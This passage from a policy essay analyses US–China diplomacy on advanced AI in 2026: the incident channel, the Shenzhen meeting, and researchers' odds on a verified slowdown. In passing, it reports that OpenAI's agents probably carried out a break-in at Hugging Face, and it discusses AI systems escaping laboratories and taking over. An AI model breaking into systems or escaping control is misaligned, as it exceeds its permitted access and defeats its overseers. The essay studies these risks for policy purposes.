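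The cause was fairly clear, since OpenAI itself concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack. That makes the summer a better test than COVID-19 of Soares's prediction that warning shots would change little. In 2014, a few laboratory accidents with an agreed cause were enough to make the US government pause some research on viruses. The AI incidents were also small and hard to explain away, but officials could not respond as simply, because the government was not funding the work and so had no grants to stop.

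### What the company heads asked for

On 12 September Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026), Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and Musk posted "Dario is right".

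Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less keen, implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

These responses partly answer Grace, who had asked whether a pause would really fail if the people leading the race decided on one. Fudenberg and Koh report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also voiced support for slowing down, so all four of the executives she named (Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis) had now backed a slower pace. Zuckerberg was not among them. But Anthropic and OpenAI promised only what a company can do alone, and a company with many outside evaluators can still train its next model as fast as before. Coordinating the pace requires agreement from competitors like Zuckerberg,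 and governments would have to be involved in a global slowdown.

The American government was not yet interested. Trump's answer came within two days of the essay and is quoted in Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026).

On 23 September Altman and Amodei took their warning to the United Nations Security Council. The Associated Press's *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all* (2026) describes the briefing. The United States and China both have permanent seats on the Council, so both governments heard about the danger from people building the technology. Neither could easily claim afterwards that it had not been warned, though their leaders may not have believed the warning.

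### What the United States and China agreed

Talks between the two governments had already begun. On 20 September, Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York, mainly to discuss trade. They also discussed AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. The 2024 Geneva talks had taken place outside those consultations. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

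Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September. The White House published the results late the next day and China's State Council followed on the 26th. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the relevant passages from both texts, which are almost identical. They contain two commitments:

- a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November in the American text and in November in the Chinese one
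- a channel through which the two governments can communicate about AI incidents

Neither commitment restricts what either country may build or lets anyone inspect it.

The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, so the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" is about AI in general. The Chinese text uses "AI". Trump said that Xi also liked the term "super intelligence", but Mint reported that China's foreign ministry replied only that it respected the American wording.

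The governments also left the word "incident" undefined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody could say what would be serious enough to justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed by VOA, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

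The Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's. Neither threshold would clearly cover an AI system that tried to escape from a laboratory and failed, although such an attempt might be the most useful early evidence that developers were losing control. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, would include accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research. A government would be most reluctant to report these incidents because they could reveal how advanced its systems were.

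A government also can't report incidents it doesn't know about. Triolo pointed out that both countries would first need rules requiring their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and then technical staff to run the channel. He thought the channel could stay useful when relations were bad, but that whether it survived would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

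Leicht wanted experts to keep an agreement ready for a crisis, and the channel looks much like the page of it that would oblige governments to report an AI system's escape. Roughly as he had expected, the channel came soon after a shock and covered one narrow problem. But his page would have set a one-day deadline for reporting, while the September text has no deadline.

### An accord with the companies

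On 29 September Trump signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee their work, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". He vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

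Outside auditors could be useful later, because verifying an agreement requires people who know how to check an AI company. But the accord falls well short of the proposal that the United States restrict its own companies first. A voluntary promise to hire auditors costs the companies very little, so it does little to persuade China that America is frightened.

### Shenzhen, and three accounts of one meeting

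In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use the next round of talks to share their best methods of testing advanced models before release, and to discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command". He also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would go beyond the September text, since each government would learn something about which dangers the other takes seriously enough to look for.

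Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The meeting lasted about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Earlier that day Trump had told the leaders at the summit that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had told them the day before that the lack of global rules was an enormous risk.

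There are three accounts of what the two presidents agreed about AI, and they do not match:

| Account | What it reports |
|---|---|
| China's official summary, 19 November | Xi said the countries should work together more closely against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control |
| Trump, 20 November | The two leaders agreed to establish "joint guardrails" on AI |
| Bessent, 20 November | The two leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved |

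The Chinese summary, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither guardrails nor the military understanding. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that Trump gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when they would be negotiated. Bessent made his claim in a television interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains it.

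If Bessent is right, the understanding covers more than the one Biden and Xi reached in Lima in 2024, which dealt only with nuclear weapons, but it is weaker in form, because both governments put the Lima statement in writing. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding also would not stop a company from training a system too capable to control, because it is a rule about who gives orders to armed forces, and loss of control could begin in a civilian data centre.

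The second round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, within the trade consultations, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. As of 4 December, it was unclear whether that round had taken place. The Shenzhen meeting had added Trump's promise and Bessent's unwritten understanding to the September agreement, but had produced no new text on AI.

Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the Miami summit of the G20, a group of large economies. Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so anything new would more likely come from a private meeting between the two presidents than from the group.

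Putting AI under the trade consultations means that it is handled by Bessent and He Lifeng, powerful officials who meet often and have other things to bargain with, such as tariffs and access to chips. But the trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. If it collapses, the AI dialogue could collapse too, for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Which danger they meant

Public statements about "AI risk" in 2026 covered at least three different fears. Some leaders worried that people might lose control of AI, some that attackers would use it, and some that a rival country would get ahead.

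Xi came closest to talking about loss of control. During the summer he said AI should be "always under human control" and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He repeated the point about human control in Washington and again in Shenzhen. The phrase fits the loss-of-control argument, but it is vague. A government that censors its internet might also want control over what AI tells its citizens.

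Trump's position had shifted further by November. In September he was still dismissing fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). On 20 November he said of super intelligence, "Problem is, it may be too super", and gave this as the reason for joint guardrails. This was only one remark, and he also promised to keep pushing for new data centres in America. Still, KJZZ, which carried NPR's report, described the guardrails as a new move from a president who had insisted that regulation would help China.

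His reasons are less clear. The same report says that he was under pressure over growing technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and that voters in both parties had shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unlimited data centre building. A president worried about outages and elections may want something he can call a guardrail even if he is not persuaded that superintelligence could escape.

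Speaking about cyberattacks, Bessent argued that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. That may be sensible policy against hackers, but it does nothing about a superintelligence that an American laboratory cannot control, and a faster American race could make such a system more likely.

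The administration was consistent on competition throughout. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. In November he said he wanted only "older chips" sold to China and would not let American companies build data centres abroad.

The governments' actions in 2026 mostly address the second and third fears. An incident channel is useful after a cyberattack, especially if one side might wrongly think the other ordered it, and chip restrictions are a tool of competition. A limit on how capable AI systems may become would address the first fear most directly, but neither government is known to have proposed one to the other.

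Some people outside the two administrations talked about the first fear directly. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published *Superintelligence is Arriving*, an essay in which he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Two months earlier, Meta had implied that no general slowdown was needed. According to VOA, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Her position is much stronger than the statement most of ControlAI's British supporters had signed, but as a member of Congress she cannot negotiate a treaty.

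### The hopeful reading

The two leading AI powers reached an agreement about two and a half months after the Hugging Face break-in, which is quick by historical standards. After the Bikini accident of 1954, the superpowers took more than four years to begin negotiating a test ban. Reporting on Plan A in July, Axios' *First look* said the Trump administration had only just come around to AI safety. If that is right, the talks followed soon after the administration became aware of the danger.

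The agreement was also probably the most important result of the September summit. Analysts cited in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) thought the AI dialogue would matter more in the long run than the extension of the tariff truce.

Some have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. They agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963 and signed the test ban that August. This shows that governments willing to set up a communication link may be willing to sign a more demanding agreement soon afterwards. But the hotline did not limit any weapons, and it did not cause the test ban, which the two governments had been negotiating for years.

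Trump's remarks that year also made it clearer what kind of agreement he might accept. In Shenzhen he objected to "globalist" regulation, and Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, had written in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". But Trump described the guardrails as something he and Xi would do, "the two of us". This position is a bigger obstacle to MIRI's draft, which relies on a new international agency, than to a deal that starts between Washington and Beijing and adds other countries later.

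### The pessimistic reading

The other reading is that Trump heard the warnings and refused to slow down. The September agreement required neither side to give up anything it wanted. Two governments that intended to race would still want a way to explain an accident before the other side mistook it for an attack.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the current US-China relationship allows. According to VOA, he reasoned that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation difficult. American officials seem confident too. Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind in developing its own chips. If both sides think they can win, the situation resembles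 1946, when most American officials expected to win a nuclear arms race.

McGuire's argument about the current relationship is persuasive for 2026, but people who call pessimism premature think better-informed leaders would change that relationship. He also said that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and build confidence. That is close to what the optimists think has been missing, so he may disagree with them more about how far the talks can go than about their value. The promise of joint guardrails came after he spoke. He will have underestimated what was possible if the two governments turn it into a written limit, but he will look right if it stays a remark at a press briefing.

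Other specialists set standards for success so low that the talks could meet them for years without slowing AI development. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was for each country to explain how it saw the risks and what it could do about them at home. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

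### How much the year should change anyone's mind

In the earlier invented example, the estimated chance that an agreement is attainable falls from 30% to 26.7% after a year in which leaders only partly understand the danger and sign no treaty. The talks that began in September should raise that estimate, but by less if a pessimist would also have predicted them.

Suppose two rivals had a 60% chance of opening talks like these if a real agreement was attainable, and a 30% chance if it wasn't. The estimate would then rise from 26.7% to about 42%. If the second figure is 55%, because a hotline is cheap and useful even to governments that mean to race, the estimate rises only to about 28%. The 55% figure seems closer to the truth. The September agreement is real progress compared with silence, but both optimists and pessimists should have expected an agreement of this sort after a frightening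 summer.

Later events could separate the two views much better:

| What to watch | Would favour the optimists | Would favour the pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| The "joint guardrails" | A written text that restricts what companies may train or release | No text, or one that covers only military orders |
| The incident channel | A government reports an accident at one of its own laboratories | A serious incident becomes public and neither side had used the channel |
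| The dialogue | It continues even if the trade truce ends | One side suspends it to gain leverage over tariffs or chips |
| A specific offer | One leader proposes limits on both countries and the other negotiates over terms | One leader refuses such an offer after acknowledging the danger |
| The next incident | Governments slow their own companies | They tighten chip controls and build faster |

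The absence of a treaty by December 2026 is, by itself, weak evidence about whether states can agree to limit advanced AI. Each of the six earlier agreements came at least two years after leaders began to take the danger seriously, and Trump had barely begun to do so. The one-year test suggested earlier would start once both presidents had said publicly that superintelligence could escape everyone's control. Xi arguably has said this, but Trump's remark that AI "may be too super" falls short. If that remark did count, the year would end in November 2027.

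## How likely researchers think an agreement is

Researchers' published estimates range from 3% to about 40%, but they are estimates of different things. Some apply only if leaders are already alarmed, some are for one particular plan, and one isn't about governments.

| Date | Estimate | What it is the chance of |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10% | Governments behaving sensibly about AI risk |
| 2022 | 7% | A prominent event making mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028 |
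| 2023 | About 40% | Serious US-China negotiations, if leaders and the public in both countries are alarmed and campaigners push hard |
| 2023 | At least 40% | Enough time to put such an agreement in place |
| July 2026 | 3–15% | Plan A, the verified slowdown described earlier |
| July 2026 | 5–20% | Plan A "or something like it" |
| August 2026 | 18% | Plan A, in Kokotajlo's view after the Hugging Face break-in |

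Nobody appears to have surveyed a representative sample of AI safety researchers on this question. The estimates come from a handful of people, several of whom wrote Plan A together, so averaging them would not give the field's opinion. Counting forum posts wouldn't either, because people with strong views are more likely to write them.

### The early estimates

Both 2022 figures come from the discussion of Soares's post on warning shots, and neither is about a treaty. Kokotajlo put a question mark after his 10% for sensible behaviour, which could have meant good domestic regulation. The 7% was the price on a prediction market that another commenter had set up, and the event it covered now looks more likely than that. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for business executives, reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in late July 2026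 asking the US government to support an international effort to pace the automation of AI research. It isn't clear how many signed because of that month's break-in.

A 2023 report on AI safety agreements between countries examines a deal in which the United States and China would ban training runs likely to produce powerful AI with the wrong goals, and would check each other's use of chips. The report considers this deal out of reach before a "risk awareness moment", the point at which concern about extreme risks makes extreme measures possible. After such a moment among leaders and the public in both countries, and with at least ten people working full-time to promote the deal, it estimates a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what to ask of China. If they did, it estimates a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow. Together, these estimates imply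 about a 40% chance of serious talks under those conditions.

"Serious" talks meant talks that would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe came first. The 40% is therefore close to a forecast of success, but only if alarm has already spread and no catastrophe interrupts the talks. The author looked for data on how often proposed agreements come about and found none, so both percentages are based on judgement. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments talked directly, without the preliminary deal among allies that the author thought most promising.

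The author expected a signed agreement to take about four years from the moment of alarm, with a 90% chance of it taking between two and eight. The estimate started from a weighted average of 4.5 years for five groups of past agreements. These ranged from multilateral agreements since 1945, which took 2.9 years on average, to the inspection agreements that richer countries made under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took 9.4 years. The author shortened the average a little because frightened leaders should move faster. If Kokotajlo is right that AI research will probably be fully automated by the end of 2028, even a two-year negotiation would have to start by the end of 2026 to finish by then.

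Another researcher then estimated at least a 40% chance that there would be enough time. Multiplying this by the first 40% gives 16%. That figure is rough and probably too low, because leaders frightened enough to negotiate seriously would probably also negotiate quickly. But the second researcher also thought there was a 44% chance that American policy elites had reached their moment of alarm by 2023, and about a 57% chance that Chinese elites had. Those estimates now look too optimistic, since Trump had only just begun to talk about joint guardrails in December 2026.

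The 2023 report also suggested that alarm in just one of the two countries might be enough, because that country could pay the other to join. The invented game described earlier did not include such payments. Country A put the risk at 1% and raced, so the frightened country B had no better option than to race too. But A gains only 2.9 by racing alone instead of joining in restraint (8.9 instead of 6), while B gains 22 if both hold back instead of both racing (6 instead of −16). B could offer A a concession worth 3, such as lower tariffs, and still be much better off. Campaigners may therefore not have to convince both governments equally. However, B would still need a way to verify that A was holding back, and A would need to trust that the payments would continue.

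### The odds on Plan A

Plan A gives a 5–20% chance of the plan "or something like it" happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Hamamoto and Friedman both report that individual authors' estimates range from 3% to 15%. The first range may be higher because "or something like it" covers more possible deals.

Hamamoto also gives the odds that five of the authors assign to the alternatives. They put 25–50% on a race at nearly full speed, which all five consider the most likely course. They put 8–25% on the United States slowing its own companies through regulation, 10–20% on the leading company choosing to slow down a little, and 8–15% on the United States sabotaging China's AI programme.

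Plan A's odds are lower than the odds of an agreement of any kind, because an indefinite international halt would also need a treaty but is counted separately, under "other". An agreement is also harder to keep than to sign. By the estimate given earlier, Plan A's deal has only about an even chance of lasting until 2040 in good shape, so someone who gives Plan A a 15% chance of starting should give it only about an 8% chance of starting and lasting that long.

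Kokotajlo's estimate for Plan A rose slightly after the Hugging Face break-in. In an interview for Lawfare on 3 August, the host, Kevin Frazier, said that Kokotajlo now put Plan A at 18%, up from 15%, and the full-speed race at 20%, down from 30%. Kokotajlo did not dispute these figures. His earlier estimate of 15% was at the top of the authors' range, so he was already at least as hopeful as any of his colleagues.

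His probability for the race fell by ten points, but his probability for Plan A rose by only three. The other seven must have gone to other outcomes, perhaps to the United States slowing down alone. The break-in seems to have convinced him that a reckless race was less likely, but not that a deal with China was much more likely. He was encouraged that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed the employees' letter. The interview took place seven weeks before Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI, so the 18% doesn't reflect those talks.

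### What one number can hide

Two people can both give an agreement a 10% chance for different reasons. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one thinks leaders have a 20% chance of understanding the danger in time and a 50% chance of agreeing if they do. The other puts those chances at 80% and 12.5%, which also multiply to 10%.

The two should want campaigners to do different things. The last two columns show how the overall chance changes if one factor or the other rises by 20 percentage points.

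| View | Leaders understand in time | They then agree | Overall | Overall, with 20 points more understanding | Overall, with 20 points more agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders won't notice | 20% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| Leaders will notice but won't agree | 80% | 12.5% | 10% | 12.5% | 26% |

On the first view, informing leaders is the better use of effort because it doubles the chance of an agreement. On the second, even perfect briefings would add only 2.5 percentage points, so people should work instead on terms that both sides could accept and on equipment for verifying compliance.

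If both presidents announced that superintelligence could escape human control, the first person's estimate should rise from 10% to 50%, while the second's should rise only to 12.5%. Asking pessimists how much such an announcement would change their estimate is probably a quicker way to find out what they believe than asking for their overall odds.

By this test, the 2023 report is closer to the first view, since it put the chance of serious talks at about 40% once alarm had spread. Kokotajlo is harder to place because his small revision could mean that he thinks alarmed governments would still struggle to agree, or that he thought the break-in had alarmed few of the people who matter.

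Forecasting sites could separate the two views by asking whether the US and Chinese governments will both publicly accept the danger by a given date and, separately, whether they will sign a binding limit within, say, three years of doing so. Campaigners could not tell from a single question about an agreement which obstacle forecasters had in mind, and if the question were loosely worded, a hotline might count as an agreement.

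### Whether pessimism fulfils itself

People who expect no agreement have little reason to work towards one, which makes an agreement less likely. The size of this effect depends on how much difference their work would have made.

The 2023 report recommended that about eight people a year work full-time on international safety agreements over the following two years, with a plausible range of four to 12. About 100 people then worked on AI governance with the long-term future in mind. The eight would do research, draft proposals and watch for opportunities, but not yet lobby for an agreement. The author guessed that a real push for an agreement would need 20 to 30 people, and thought it worth making only if a large part of the field joined in.

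That last condition could keep researchers from acting. A researcher might gladly join a campaign of 25 people but see no point in joining a campaign of three. If everyone expects the others to stay away, nobody will start, and pessimists can later cite the lack of progress as evidence that they were right. The researchers would then be in an assurance game much like the one between the two countries.

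The author advised waiting for an unusually good opportunity, rather than giving up, and then moving perhaps 20 to 30 people onto it. One example was world leaders seriously expressing interest in AI safety agreements, which Trump and Xi arguably did in the autumn of 2026. Anyone persuaded by this advice in 2023 now has some reason to think that such an opportunity has come.

The influence of a few dozen people is easy to exaggerate. Suppose an agreement had a 12% chance if 30 people worked on it and an 8% chance if nobody did. Pessimists who predicted 8% and therefore did no work on it would help to make their forecast accurate, but an agreement would probably fail even if all 30 worked on it. Pessimism among researchers can make a likely agreement unlikely only if their work is decisive, and presidents have many other reasons for what they do. A forecast would be easier to interpret if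 it stated how much effort it assumed, as the 2023 report did.

Pessimism could do more damage by spreading to governments. In the invented game, a country that puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% should hold back only if it is at least 72% confident that its rival will too. Advisers who tell a president that China will almost certainly race are therefore in effect advising the president to race. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the researcher Richard Ngo had criticised his team for writing so much about a race with China, which Ngo thought had reinforced the idea that there was a race somebody could win. Kokotajlo replied that policymakers already thought in those terms and he had wanted to start from their view, but he conceded that Ngo might be right.

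*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* replies "Not with that attitude" to the objection that America or China would never agree, and tells anyone who really believes the objection to start working on an alternative. This is a reasonable reply to someone who has given up without checking, but it doesn't answer a pessimist who has studied what Beijing wants, because a more hopeful attitude among researchers would not change that.

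### Whether low odds are worth acting on

*AI 2040* calls Plan A "plausible enough to aim for" but unlikely to happen. Whether it is worth aiming for depends on what an agreement would achieve, what people would have to give up to pursue one, and what harm a failed attempt could do.

Eli Lifland estimates that humanity would have a 72% chance of avoiding an AI takeover under Plan A and a 25% chance in a full-speed race, according to Hamamoto. On those estimates, each percentage point of probability shifted from the race to Plan A would cut the chance of a takeover by almost half a point, and few other things that 30 people could do would reduce so large a risk by as much. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise figures, and he is assessing a plan he helped to write. He and his colleagues don't think the plan is safe. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo sees roughly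 a 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A and compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but considers every alternative worse.

Raising the chance of an agreement has less benefit in the eyes of people who are less worried about AI. For someone who thinks a race has only a 5% chance of ending in a takeover, each percentage point added to the chance of an agreement lowers the risk of takeover by at most 0.05 points. That might be enough to justify a small campaign, but hardly enough to justify halting an industry.

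The main drawback of assigning people to pursue an agreement is that they would have less time for other work. In 2023, a push by 20 to 30 people would have taken a fifth to a third of the field away from that work, which includes domestic regulation. People who expect a race to happen anyway may reasonably think that the other work would save more lives.

A failed attempt could also do harm. The 2023 report warns that raising the alarm might create excitement about AI, attract reckless developers or prompt a government crash programme. A dramatic campaign can also damage its supporters' credibility. The report's example is "Slaughterbots", a campaign against killer drones that some people in the US government reportedly saw as sensationalist.

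Suppose a campaign raises the chance of Plan A by two percentage points. On Lifland's figures, that increase would cut the risk of a takeover by 0.94 points. But if the campaign also has a 5% chance of provoking a crash programme that raises the risk by 20 points, it adds one point of expected risk, so it does slightly more harm than good. The campaign figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows that neither the large benefit of Plan A nor its low probability settles whether a campaign is worthwhile.

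A failed attempt at a deal with China might also lead to domestic regulation that slows American companies. On Lifland's figures, the chance of avoiding a takeover would then be 45%, which is 20 points higher than in the race, compared with a gain of 47 points for Plan A. Kokotajlo seems to have this kind of regulation in mind. On 30 September he told a US Senate subcommittee that the leading companies should use far less of their compute to automate AI research, perhaps 10% instead of about half, according to Hamamoto. Congress could require this without China's agreement.

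Some preparation carries little of this risk. Building tools to monitor compute, for example, is much less likely to start a race than telling a president that superintelligence wins wars. The 2023 report's author rated these tools as extremely valuable, and they would be useful for domestic rules as well as a treaty. The equipment would take a year or two to get ready, so if people wait for political will before starting, it may have faded by the time they finish.
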